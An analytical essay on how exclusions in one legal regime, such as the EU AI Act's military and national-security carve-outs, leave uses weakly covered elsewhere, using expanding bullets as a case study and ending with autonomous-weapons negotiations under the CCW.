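# Regulatory seams: how AI restrictions in one legal regime leave uses uncovered in another

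## What a regulatory seam is and which bodies of law meet at one

A regulatory seam is a boundary between two legal regimes where one excludes a use and the other covers it weakly or not at all. Seams appear mostly around dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses, such as toxic chemicals, nuclear fuel and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). No single law governs such a technology. Separate bodies of law cover soldiers in battle, police officers, exporters and makers of consumer products. Each has a scope clause, which sets the actors, purposes, places and items the law covers. Many scope clauses exclude a use, user or item that the law would otherwise cover. An exclusion opens a seam when no other law covers the excluded use well.

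Military lawyers already use the word "seam" about AI, as in the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict*, which concerns AI-enabled cyber operations. An essay in Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) argues that AI is dual-use to an unprecedented degree, because its mostly commercial development feeds military and security uses at every stage, and that separate civilian and military rules for it are therefore untenable. Dual use alone does not establish that conclusion, because whether a technology escapes the law when it crosses a legal boundary depends on what the law on the other side requires.

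### Loopholes, weak enforcement and permission

A loophole exists when a single law governs the actor and the situation, but its wording fails to cover something it was meant to prevent. The Hague Declaration of 1899, which bans bullets that expand in the body, has one. Coupland and Loye (2003), in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, point out that the ban depends on how the bullet is built, so an army can follow the wording and still inflict the very large wounds that the treaty aimed to prevent. Some bullets that do not expand tumble inside the body and do similar damage. The law of war still governs an army that fires them, and the gap is only in the declaration's definition of a banned bullet.

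Weak enforcement is a different problem, because the rule plainly covers the conduct but nobody punishes offenders. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of military law, argues in an essay for the Hoover Institution that weak enforcement undermined compliance with the same bullet ban. Coupland and Loye viewed compliance more favourably, as they knew of allegations against states but of no proven violation. Whoever is right, the remedy would be inspectors and prosecutors, and widening the rule's scope would add little.

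Lawmakers also permit things on purpose. The UN's Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, adopted in 1990, allow a police officer to shoot a person who poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury, if less extreme means would fail. The drafters considered this case and attached conditions to it, though a critic may find the rule too lenient. Permissions and exclusions can look alike because both leave a use lawful under the text in question. But a permission keeps the use inside that law, with conditions, while an exclusion leaves it to other law, which may be strict, weak or missing. So even a deliberate exclusion can open a seam.

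### Four ways to draw the boundary

Lawmakers draw the edge of a law by user, by purpose, by place or by item.

The facial-recognition company Clearview AI, which built its system from face images taken off the internet, illustrates a boundary by user. Privacy International's *On the Applicable Legal Frameworks and Regulatory Gaps* recounts that data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France, Germany, Austria and elsewhere found the practice unlawful. Clearview then offered its services free to Ukraine's defence ministry and advertised some 2 billion images from the Russian social network VKontakte. A defence ministry at war answers to a different body of law from a company selling in Europe. (Ukraine is also outside the EU, so place mattered too; real cases often combine boundaries.)

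Some boundaries depend on a system's purpose, as in the EU's AI Act, which excludes systems meant for military use. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* quotes experts who worry about military systems that are later put to civilian use.

The boundary in export control is usually geographic. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to listed countries, largely to keep the chips from reaching China. The restriction applies when a chip leaves the country, so it does not limit how a buyer in the United States uses the same chip.

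The boundary between kinds of item is the least obvious. Humanitarian law protects civilian "objects" from attack, but lawyers have not settled whether data count as an object, or as property. The rules that protect the building where the servers stand may therefore not cover an army's destruction of a civilian database, or its seizure of one, perhaps to train a targeting model.

### The regimes and who enforces them

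International humanitarian law governs how parties fight an armed conflict and whom they must spare. It binds states and organised armed groups, and through them individual fighters. States enforce it mainly against their own forces, through military discipline and criminal trials. The International Criminal Court can also try individuals for war crimes where it has jurisdiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes the law and visits people the law protects, but cannot punish anyone.

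International human rights law binds states in how they treat people under their jurisdiction. It applies at all times, including in war, as the ICRC's *The Use of Force in Law Enforcement Operations* explains. The right most relevant to police use of force is the right to life. The European and Inter-American Courts of Human Rights and the UN Human Rights Committee have interpreted what that right requires, though their authority over a state depends on which treaties it has joined. Much of the detail comes from the Basic Principles and a 1979 UN code of conduct for police. Neither is a binding treaty, but human rights bodies routinely use both to decide whether a killing was arbitrary.

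During a war these two bodies of law apply side by side, and the type of operation determines which rules govern. Soldiers who attack an enemy position follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities. Soldiers who arrest a thief in an occupied town are doing law enforcement, and human rights standards mainly govern their use of force. Both sets of rules contain a principle called "proportionality", but it differs between them. In battle, a commander weighs the expected military advantage of an attack against the incidental loss of civilian lives. A police officer weighs the threat from a suspect against the harm that force would do to the suspect and bystanders.

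The pairing seems to protect privacy least. Neither humanitarian law treaties nor the customary rules identified by the ICRC explicitly mention privacy or data protection, and Privacy International reports controversy over whether and how those rights apply in armed conflict. As a stopgap, some lawyers propose extending the existing duty of armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians to intelligence gathering and data collection.

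Export control applies to any company, university or private person who sends controlled items, software or technical knowledge abroad. National licensing offices grant or refuse permission, and customs officers and prosecutors pursue those who export without it. Governments coordinate what they control through agreements such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers dual-use technologies and includes 42 countries. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-Edged Tech* takes its definition of dual-use from that agreement. Each government still makes its own licensing decisions.

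Domestic police and surveillance law binds the police and intelligence services of one country. It consists of statutes on searches, warrants and force, as well as police manuals and standing orders, and it varies widely between countries. Courts enforce it when someone brings a case, and parliaments, inspectorates and complaints bodies supervise from outside. Secrecy makes court enforcement of surveillance law harder, because people seldom sue over monitoring they don't know about.

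Civilian product regulation binds the companies that make, sell or deploy a product. Regulators can demand documents, order a product off the market and impose fines. The AI Act is a regulation of this kind, and data protection law works similarly, with its own authorities.

These regimes apply to different parties, so a use may leave one regime simply because responsibility passes from a company to a ministry. Private activity can also move abruptly into the military sphere. If a private firm supplies satellite services that an army uses to plan a specific attack, its staff may count as taking a direct part in hostilities and lose their protection as civilians for as long as the support lasts.

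### Expanding bullets

Four questions help to tell a seam from an ordinary division between laws, and they apply to any technology:

1. What did the law exclude?
2. What other law applied to the excluded use?
3. Did anyone use the opening?
4. Did anyone close it?

Expanding bullets are a good test case because almost everyone agrees on the facts, yet people still disagree about how to interpret them. According to Longuet (2017), in *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities*, police use only two kinds of weapon that are explicitly banned in the conduct of hostilities. These are riot control agents, such as tear gas, and bullets that flatten or expand when they enter the body.

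British forces in India adopted expanding bullets in the 1890s. Their new .303 rifle round passed cleanly through a man and often failed to stop him, so the ammunition factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, cut back the hard jacket at the tip to expose the soft lead core. The original bullet gave up about 20% of its energy in the body, while the altered one gave up about 80%, causing dreadful wounds. At The Hague in July 1899, twenty-two states voted to ban expanding bullets. Britain and the United States voted against the ban, and Portugal abstained.

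The scope clause of the *Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets* binds its parties only "in the case of a war between two or more of them", and the declaration lapses once a state outside the treaty joins that war. This excludes policing, as well as civil wars, colonial campaigns and any war against a state that never joined. The exclusion of policing has had a very different history from the others.

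#### Police use

Many police forces, including those in New York, France and several Swiss cantons, have used expanding bullets. The usual defence begins with the lower energy of police bullets. The British dum-dum left the rifle with 3,136 joules of kinetic energy, while a 9 mm pistol round, a common police cartridge, leaves the barrel with 490. Coupland and Loye, in a passage that Longuet quotes, estimate that even with surgical care a 500-joule abdominal wound kills about 12% of people, and a 3,000-joule wound kills more than 50% and perhaps nearer 90%. A police bullet may therefore expand and still do far less damage than the dum-dum that alarmed the delegates in 1899.

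The ICRC's *The Use of Weapons and Equipment in Law Enforcement Operations* (2020) adds that an expanding bullet is less likely to pass through its target and hit a bystander, and that police officers fire rarely while soldiers fire on a vast scale, so lifting the ban in war would multiply the worst wounds. The rules on when to shoot also differ. A soldier may generally attack enemy combatants until they surrender or are out of action, even if they threaten no one at that moment, while a police officer may shoot to kill only when that is strictly unavoidable to protect life.

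These arguments are not equally strong. The argument from energy covers only pistols, and police marksmen sometimes use rifles. In March 2000 a Swiss police sniper used a military rifle and an expanding bullet to kill an armed man who had seriously wounded an officer and then barricaded himself in his flat. The concern for bystanders also applies in war, at least in towns. The stricter rule on opening fire holds in every case, and Longuet relies on it where the other arguments fail.

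Critics fault the difference for opposite reasons. Civil society groups object that police may fire expanding bullets at citizens when armies may not fire them at enemies. They can cite the International Court of Justice, which wrote in 1949 that elementary considerations of humanity are "even more exacting in peace than in war". The US Defense Department argues in its 2015 Law of War Manual that, since police use the bullets so widely, states evidently do not think them inherently inhumane, and soldiers may use them too unless the bullets are calculated to cause superfluous injury.

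Neither criticism shows that police use of the bullets falls into a gap between two bodies of law. Human rights law and domestic law both govern it, and they restrict the decision to fire more strictly than the law of war does. They regulate the choice of ammunition less fully. The ICRC notes that no international standard exists for judging whether a particular type of weapon is lawful in policing, so each state has to assess its own weapons. Where a state lets its police shoot without consequence, the best argument for the bullets fails in practice, though the fault is weak enforcement. Treating police use separately looks like a reasoned distinction, even if the reasons come from later lawyers and not from the 1899 text.

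#### Wars outside the treaty

The other exclusions did open a seam. Many colonial powers argued that the ban applied only to wars among European nations, and the scope clause supported this argument because the peoples they fought were not parties. The earlier treaty against exploding bullets, signed at St Petersburg in 1868, also applied only to wars among its members, so it did not protect those peoples either.

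Customary law has since closed most of this gap. It binds states through general practice that they accept as law, whether or not they signed a treaty. In *Expanding Bullets (Rule 77)*, part of the ICRC's study of customary law, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005) conclude that the ban now applies in both international and internal conflicts. Only 34 states ever joined the Declaration, but many others follow it, and the statute of the International Criminal Court lists use of the bullets as a war crime.

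The United States is the main dissenter. It never joined the Declaration, and a 2013 Defense Department review found that the ban is not customary law. In Just Security's *The DOD Law of War Manual Returns Hollow Point Bullets*, a military lawyer defends that view with reports from Iraq and Afghanistan, where standard rifle rounds passed through their targets or ricocheted and endangered civilians. The lawyer also notes that the international court can convict a shooter only if the shooter knew the bullets would uselessly aggravate suffering. Longuet replies that humanitarian law treats the protection of civilians and the ban on unnecessary suffering as equally basic, so an army may not protect civilians by inflicting worse wounds on combatants.

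#### Soldiers doing police work

The hardest cases arise when soldiers do police work during a war. US forces have used expanding bullets in counter-terrorism and hostage rescue operations, some of them during armed conflicts. In *Old Laws, New Bullets*, a paper for the European land forces' organisation Finabel, Trobec (2026) sees an exception emerging in state practice and legal writing for armed forces in "police like" operations.

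Longuet would accept that exception for a planned hostage rescue, because its aim is to save the captives and not to gain a military advantage. The rescuers would also have to obey the police rules on opening fire. Longuet would refuse the exception for ordinary troops. A soldier on patrol in occupied territory may meet resistance fighters and, an hour later, an attack on civilians. Issuing that soldier different ammunition for each body of law would risk the wrong kind being used. The ICRC likewise tells authorities to keep police ammunition out of combat, especially where the same forces do both policing and fighting. If armies adopt police bullets without the police limits on opening fire that justify them, soldiers will have the ammunition allowed by one body of law and the freedom to shoot allowed by the other.

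## Four views of what to do about seams

A government that worries about expanding bullets has four broad options. It can extend the wartime ban to the police. It can keep two sets of rules and guard the boundary between them, as the ICRC advises. It can leave the rules alone and use existing law to punish officers who shoot unlawfully. Or it can control factories and dealers, so that the rounds reach only approved buyers.

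Four options recur in debates about AI: one rule for every setting, separate regimes by design, better enforcement of general law, and duties on whoever supplies the technology. Few writers hold any of these views without qualification, and several of those below argue for parts of two.

### One rule for every setting

Jimena Viveros Álvarez argues against separate civilian and military rules in *Piercing the Veil*, an Opinio Juris essay that starts with how the two domains already overlap. SpaceX sells satellite internet to civilians, and Ukraine's forces use the same Starlink network for military communications. Executives of four technology companies, including Palantir and OpenAI, became lieutenant colonels in the US military in June 2025. Rule-makers, however, keep the two domains apart. When the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in August 2025,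 it limited both to non-military matters. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations wrote a guide for developers of AI in "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications", but didn't define dual use or include any provision for it. Viveros Álvarez expects these gaps to matter most in the grey zone between war and peace, where armed forces and police are most likely to deploy autonomous systems.

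The proposed remedy has two tiers. The upper tier would ban some uses of AI in every domain, such as mass surveillance and weapons that attack with no human oversight. The lower tier would impose duties on other systems according to their risk. A global body would verify compliance and enforce the rules. Viveros Álvarez denies that this would merge war and peace into a single legal condition. The protections of humanitarian law and human rights law would both remain, and the common rules would connect them.

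Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic want rules that cover a narrower subject but just as many settings. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) calls for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets from sensor data without a person approving each attack. The treaty would apply "under any circumstances", including peacetime policing. Its general duty would be to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, whatever the device, so a new device or a new kind of user would not fall outside it.

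European digital rights groups worry mainly that authorities could escape AI rules by labelling a use as national security. In *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), published by the European Digital Rights network (EDRi), the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan describes how police could put a protest under AI surveillance and cite national security to avoid the AI Act's stricter rules for law enforcement. The group asks Slovenia to define national security uses narrowly in its own law and to list every public-sector AI system, including those of the security services, in a public register. Other campaigners raised the same worry with the Council of Europe, a 46-state human rights organisation separate from the EU, while it was negotiating a convention on AI. The open letter in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs* asked negotiators to cover companies and public bodies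 equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security.

These writers mostly describe seams, but the American legal scholar William Buzbee offered a theory in 2003 of why they persist, the "regulatory commons". The name adapts the problem of the shared pasture, which each herder overgrazes because nobody owns it. When many regulators could act on a problem, none of them owns it, and each does too little. Regulators are unlikely to be blamed for leaving the problem alone, and if they act, decisions by other regulators, whom they cannot control, may make the new rule ineffective. Doing nothing is therefore safer than spending political effort on a problem that is unlikely to bring them credit.

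The theory fits a surveillance tool that one company sells to an army, a police force and a border agency. A data protection authority, a defence inspectorate and an export licensing office could each object to part of the business, but each could reasonably wait for the others to act. A single rule under one responsible body would remove that reason to wait.

Buzbee's theory explains neglect, but many of the exclusions in AI law are deliberate. In 2021, EU governments sought a broad national security exclusion in a proposed privacy regulation, and they later secured an almost identical one in the AI Act. The theory applies better to what happens after a deliberate exclusion, when national parliaments and inspectorates could fill the gap but each has reason not to hurry.

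The mixing of civilian and military technology, which Viveros Álvarez documents well, is also weaker evidence for a single rule than it seems. The example of expanding bullets showed that the same item can justifiably fall under different rules in war and in policing, so an advocate of one rule has to show that it suits both settings. Human Rights Watch's proposed rule, human control over force, plausibly does. A single standard for acceptable error rates in facial matching would be much harder to defend, because a mistaken match delays a traveller by some minutes at a passport gate but can kill someone in targeting.

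### Separate regimes by design

EU legislators gave their reasons for excluding military, defence and national security uses from the EU AI Act in *Recital 24*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's binding text. On military and defence uses, they wrote that public international law is the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. On national security, they cited the operational needs of the work and the national rules that already apply to it. For both exclusions, they also cited the EU's founding treaty, which leaves national security to the member states.

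The argument from fit depends on a better-suited law existing elsewhere, and anyone can check whether one does. The argument from competence concerns who has the power to legislate, and would be just as strong if the member states had no rules at all. A legislator who relies on competence alone has therefore explained the exclusion without showing that any other law covers the excluded uses.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of civilian rules for general-purpose AI, notes defence and national security exclusions comparable to the EU's across its sample.

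For frontier AI, the best argument for separating civilian and military rules concerns timing. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an international organisation that would certify states, not companies, for meeting agreed safety standards. They deliberately limit it to civilian AI. Private companies do most frontier development, so they expect serious risks to appear there first. Arms control will be slow and difficult, while international aviation and shipping already provide examples of civilian regulation. They add that the civilian system could be used to test methods that might later govern militaries. On this reasoning, a negotiator who insists on covering armies from the start delays protection against the nearer danger.

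*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives a political reason for the difference in speed. States tend to treat one side's gain in security as the other's loss. This may be less true of civilian uses, where regulation can leave everyone better off.

Trager and colleagues distinguish civilian from military AI in two ways that can conflict. One test is how the AI is applied. The other is who built it, and it counts AI as civilian unless a state directly oversaw its construction for sensitive work such as defence or intelligence. A commercial model that an army buys is therefore military under the first test but civilian under the second. The builder test would keep the developer's safety duties in place after the sale, while the application test might end them.

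Another argument for separation is that it would protect civilian institutions. Under Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. Armies increasingly rely on commercial cloud computing, publicly available models and civilian researchers, and it is unclear how the rule applies to models, data and computing facilities that serve both civilian and military users. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) therefore urges universities and other civilian institutions to disclose military funding and to keep military personnel, models and infrastructure apart from their own. This would separate the organisations as well as the laws, and so address the mixing that Viveros Álvarez considers irreversible.

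#### Regime complexes

Political scientists call the patchwork that separate rule-making produces a regime complex. Raustiala and Victor, in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), define it as a set of partly overlapping institutions that govern one subject, with no agreed ranking among them. They study the ownership of seeds and plant genes, where they count five international regimes.

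Its history shows how states behave when they can choose between regimes. In 1983 developing countries used the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, where they held a majority, to declare plant genes the common heritage of mankind. The United States preferred to bargain in the trade talks that led to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where it could make access to its market conditional on stronger intellectual property rights. Choosing the venue that favours one's own interests is called forum shopping. Some states went further and wrote rules in one body that deliberately contradicted another body's rules, to force a renegotiation. Raustiala and Victor call this strategic inconsistency.

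Negotiators usually try to avoid such clashes by marking boundaries. In the late 1990s, states negotiating rules on trade in genetically engineered goods argued at length over a "savings clause", a provision meant to protect existing WTO rules from the new agreement. Lawyers still dispute whether such clauses work. When boundaries fail, conflicts appear at what Raustiala and Victor call the "joints" between regimes, and these conflicts then shape the next round of talks. Governments eventually negotiated a new treaty on plant genetic resources largely to resolve such conflicts.

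This is moderately good news for anyone who favours separate regimes, because patchworks can repair themselves. But the repair mechanism that Raustiala and Victor describe depends on visible conflict, so it should work less well on gaps than on overlaps. The plant regimes had overlapping rules, and when two rules contradict each other, somebody has a reason to complain. At a seam, no rules conflict, and the people affected may have no rule to invoke.

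In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2010), Victor and Keohane argue that a set of linked, partial regimes can have advantages over any politically feasible comprehensive regime, especially in flexibility, if it meets certain conditions. A summary from Harvard's Belfer Center lists six, including that the parts reinforce one another and that participants are accountable. The summary also includes a warning that dispersed institutions can produce chaos and create more points at which someone can block progress. Victor and Keohane rated the climate regimes of 2010 low on all six conditions.

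#### Why partial rules may attract more states

Treaty scholars use "breadth" for the number of states that join a treaty and "depth" for how much it demands of them. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) explains the trade-off between the two. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change cut its legal obligations so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval, which weakened the treaty for every other party too. Separate agreements let a reluctant power accept some commitments and refuse others. For military AI, the paper reports a proposal to split the subject into small treaties on testing standards, liability and limits to operational use, in the hope that major powers would ratify at least a few.

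Large negotiations are also slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. And a central institution that fails can discredit later attempts.

Cihon and colleagues do not conclude that fragmentation is better, and one of their examples shows how it can do harm. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons to replace the chemicals that damaged it. Hydrofluorocarbons are potent greenhouse gases, so for decades the treaty promoted a substance that worsened climate change, which other treaties existed to address. States eventually amended the ozone treaty to remedy this, but the gases had been in use since the late 1980s.

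### General law already applies

A use excluded from an AI law is still subject to other law. The UN General Assembly affirmed in resolution 79/239 that international law, including human rights law, applies to AI throughout its life cycle. An essay in War on the Rocks, an American outlet on defence and strategy, argues that AI does not change states' obligations under domestic or international law. On this view, AI is a tool, and the law that governs it depends on how people use it.

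The argument is particularly strong in Europe, where courts rule on security matters. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, points out that the European Convention on Human Rights binds every EU member state and has no general exclusion for national security. The EU's Court of Justice has also read national security exclusions in EU law narrowly. An intelligence service that the AI Act doesn't cover may therefore still be subject to data protection law, constitutional rights and review by a judge.

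Advocates of a single rule accept much of this. Human Rights Watch bases its case for a new treaty on human rights law that already covers both war and peace. Danes je nov dan accepts that states must respect proportionality even when they act for national security. Viveros Álvarez agrees that existing international law applies to AI in armed conflict. So they are arguing that general law is insufficient, not that it is absent.

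People who trust general law conclude that if the rights exist and governments violate them anyway, the problem is enforcement: secrecy, weak courts, and inspectors without access. A government that ignores court rulings on surveillance will probably ignore a new AI statute too. On this view, campaigners would do better to demand access to files, a right to sue without proof of having been watched, and supervisors with enough staff.

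The difficulty is that enforcement and coverage depend on each other. Human rights law requires interferences with privacy to be necessary and proportionate, but leaves much of the detail to each state. It does not specify how agencies should test a system for errors before using it, or which records they should keep. A court can find afterwards that a particular use violated someone's rights, but an inspector cannot penalise an agency for skipping a test that the law did not require. The international rules on police ammunition are incomplete in the same way.

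Vogiatzoglou offers a partial answer, arguing that the AI Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness and transparency are very basic and have numerous exceptions for police. If so, an agency outside the Act escapes few obligations. But this defense of general law depends on the AI law being weak, so it loses its force as soon as a legislature strengthens that law.

The War on the Rocks essay cautions against applying this view too simply to defence. Many military AI systems have no direct connection to killing, even if they increase its pace or scale, so the essay calls treating humanitarian law as their only framework a category mistake. A tool that ranks soldiers for promotion or sorts intercepted messages may cause harm that the rules on attacks do not address.

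### Duties at the source

The last group of proposals would move the duty from the user to whoever makes or supplies the technology. There are far fewer makers than users, and a duty on the maker applies before anyone knows who the user will be. If a developer must remove a dangerous ability from a model, soldiers, police and private buyers all get the model without it.

Commercial pressure may even extend civilian rules to uses that the law excludes. Vogiatzoglou notes that national security agencies may lack the money and skills to build AI systems themselves, so they turn to industry. A company that wants to sell to both police and intelligence services could build a separate version that does not comply with the AI Act, but the market for it may be too small to cover the cost. Because this prediction depends on business decisions, Vogiatzoglou concludes that the providers are the ones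 to watch.

Governments can place the duty at several points in the supply chain. Trager and colleagues propose that participating states ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and that they be allowed to withhold specialised chips from those countries. They think this would make enforcement easier, because states that impose penalties after a violation have to agree each time to act together, while governments whose domestic law already includes the trade restrictions would have to cooperate to avoid enforcing them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) also suggests rewarding states that take part with access to AI technology or computing resources. It notes that states may fear inspections that expose their secrets to adversaries.

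*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) addresses AI capabilities that can serve both attackers and defenders. There is reason to restrict a model that finds software flaws and writes code to exploit them, but allied cybersecurity agencies need it for defence. The paper recommends that leading AI companies create access schemes that give priority to national cyber agencies, critical infrastructure operators and incident responders in allied countries. It also recommends that governments define which uses need state oversight and build institutions that can punish violations. Although the proposal controls access at the source, it still depends on the user's identity, because someone must decide who counts as a defender.

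Two objections concern how well such rules work. Many governments use the amount of computing power that went into training a model as a sign of how dangerous it is. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) accepts that computing power matters, but calls thresholds based on it an unstable substitute for defining weapon-related capabilities and testing for them. The paper prefers benchmarks, but notes that developers can optimise for a test and that a central testing body can become a bottleneck that favours those with privileged access. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) find that governance below the level of the state reduces some risks, but fails when the rewards of a harmful act outweigh the disapproval of others. A large defence contract could be such a reward.

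Source-level duties work best for abilities that are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, such as detailed help with making a biological weapon. They are less suited to surveillance, because a face search uses the same software with or without a warrant. The developer cannot remove only the unlawful searches, and usually cannot see which searches are unlawful. A state with its own engineers may not need an outside supplier, in which case duties on commercial developers do not affect it.

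### Where the views part

The four views differ partly on values, such as how much secrecy a state may claim, but much of the disagreement depends on four factual points.

**Whether other law reaches the excluded use.** Trusting general law makes sense only if it does, and so does defending separate regimes on the ground that each fits its field. A treaty whose wording covers the use is a start, but better evidence would be a rule setting out what an agency must do before it deploys a system, an overseer who can see the system, and a case in which somebody affected obtained a remedy. The survey of twenty jurisdictions left defence out of its counts because governments often regulate it through unpublished documents, and outsiders cannot tell an unpublished rule from a missing one. Researchers who find no military AI rules therefore cannot conclude that none exist, nor can they take a ministry's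 reference to internal rules as proof that those rules are adequate.

**Whether governments exploit the opening.** The Slovenian protest example is a scenario, so it shows only that governments could exploit the opening. Simply using a technology outside the main law is also weak evidence, because the government might have done the same under stricter rules. Stronger evidence would concern motive and timing, such as an agency relabeling an operation as national security after a law takes effect, a procurement file that gives the exclusion as a reason, or a government citing the exclusion in court to stop an inquiry. Vogiatzoglou names the scandal over Pegasus, a spyware program, as a precedent in which officials invoked national security broadly to avoid EU oversight. Evidence against exploitation would be an exclusion that stayed open for decades without abuse, even though governments were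 able and tempted to use it.

Whether rules at the source reach every user depends on the user's alternatives. A supplier's refusal matters only if the customer cannot buy from a competitor, run a model whose weights anyone can download, or build its own system. Researchers could test this by following a refused customer to see what it did next. It also matters whether a developer keeps its legal duties when it sells to the state, or whether the exclusion that covers a ministry also covers its supplier. Recital 24 applies the AI Act's exclusion to public and private entities alike, which makes it less likely that regulators could reach an excluded use through the company behind it.

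**How wide coverage can reduce participation.** The Council of Europe's AI convention is the closest thing to a direct test of this effect. Talks stalled in January 2024 over whether to cover private companies. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that bound private companies. They wanted each signatory to choose whether to include its companies, while the EU wanted inclusion to be the default, with a right to opt out. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reports that the final text exempts most private-sector activity and national security uses. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel then signed on the first day, 5 September 2024 (European Commission, 2025).

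The sequence fits the claim that narrower coverage brings more signatures but does not prove it, because nobody put the broader text to a vote and a threat made in negotiations may be a bluff. The narrowing also did not bring in China. Signing is only a step towards ratification, which makes a treaty binding. EU governments gave up little by conceding, since the AI Act would bind them anyway, and many of them told negotiators that wide participation mattered more than an ambitious text. Hoxtell expects the exemptions to limit the convention's effect.

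Statistics from another field suggest that the trade-off between strict terms and wide participation is less rigid than negotiators assume. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) studied more than 200 global environmental treaties in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* Treaties with more specific obligations had fewer ratifications, but monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect, and treaties that offered assistance or a way to settle disputes attracted more states. A drafter might therefore be able to keep strict inspection and offset it with technical help. But the study covers only completed treaties, so it omits those that failed in negotiation because of strict terms. It also measures what treaties demand, not which users and purposes they cover. The clearest evidence of how much covering armies and intelligence services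 reduces participation would come from treaties on the same subject that differ mainly in their scope clauses, and from the reasons states gave for joining one and refusing the other.

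## Does human rights law cover what weapons talks leave out? Autonomous weapons in war and policing

Since 2014 governments have discussed autonomous weapons under a treaty that covers only armed conflict, although police forces and border guards could also use them. Human rights law applies to police, border guards and soldiers, so if general law can close this kind of gap anywhere, it should be able to do so here.

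### Why the talks concern armed conflict

The subject first came up in a human rights body, when Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned about autonomous weapons in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. Within months, states took up the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch attributes the talks' focus on humanitarian law to that choice of forum.

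The CCW originally covered mainly wars between states. In 2001 its parties extended it to civil wars, but added that it does not apply to "internal disturbances and tensions" such as riots and isolated acts of violence. This exclusion leaves out armed robots at a demonstration or a siege, automated guns on a peaceful border, and raids or killings outside any armed conflict. However, the 2001 amendment lets later protocols set their own scope, so negotiators could include policing in a protocol on autonomous weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so they could do this only if no state objected.

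The preparatory work has stayed within the same limits. During the last negotiating session, in September 2026, the UN's disarmament research institute ran four workshops for delegates. The scenarios were all set in wars between states or civil wars, according to the meeting page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA (2026). The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the government experts who ran the talks, does not mention human rights law or policing. Most of its rules apply international humanitarian law (IHL) to the new weapons, for instance by prohibiting inherently indiscriminate systems. One phrase is broader, requiring human judgement and control to ensure compliance with "international law, in particular IHL".

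Delegates argued over that phrase in September 2026. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the session, Bonnie Docherty welcomed the wording because it recognised that several bodies of law apply. Docherty also wanted explicit references to human rights law and a ban on systems that target people, but said both could wait for treaty negotiations.

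The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, shows how states disagreed. Panama and Bangladesh wanted to keep the wider phrase, and Bangladesh mentioned human rights obligations. Israel wanted to refer only to humanitarian law and warned against "importing obligations from other legal regimes". The United Kingdom and Canada supported an American proposal to refer to the law applicable in armed conflict.

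The next day the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, aligned the disputed passage with the CCW's preamble, according to a second United Nations transcript. The group adopted its report on 4 September. Presenting it a week later, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, in den Bosch summarised the requirement as control and human judgment to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". A state that believes human rights law applies in war can still read it into those words, but they cannot be read to cover a police operation in peacetime.

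The experts' definition of the weapons is broader than their rules. According to a United Nations transcript of the closing stage, In den Bosch told delegates that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its main function or the purpose it was designed for. An automated gun therefore meets the definition whether an army or a police force owns it, but the group wrote rules only for the army.

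The December draft also included a paragraph that would have required states to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law. It might have indirectly limited police use by keeping some systems off the market for every buyer. In den Bosch removed it because some states rejected the mandatory "shall", while a weaker "should" risked diluting existing duties.

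### The two tests for lethal force

In war, an attack must be aimed at a lawful target (distinction) and satisfy the battlefield version of proportionality. In policing, a killing must be necessary, satisfy the police version of proportionality, and be a last resort. Human Rights Watch stresses that these three tests are cumulative, so a killing that fails any one is arbitrary and violates the right to life.

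| Question | Conduct of hostilities | Policing |
|---|---|---|
| Whom may the shooter target? | Enemy fighters, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting | Only a person whose own conduct endangers life |
| Must the target be a threat at that moment? | No, unless they have surrendered, been captured or are too badly wounded to fight | Yes, and the threat must be of death or serious injury |
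| What does proportionality weigh? | Expected civilian harm against expected military advantage | The harm from force against the threat the person poses |
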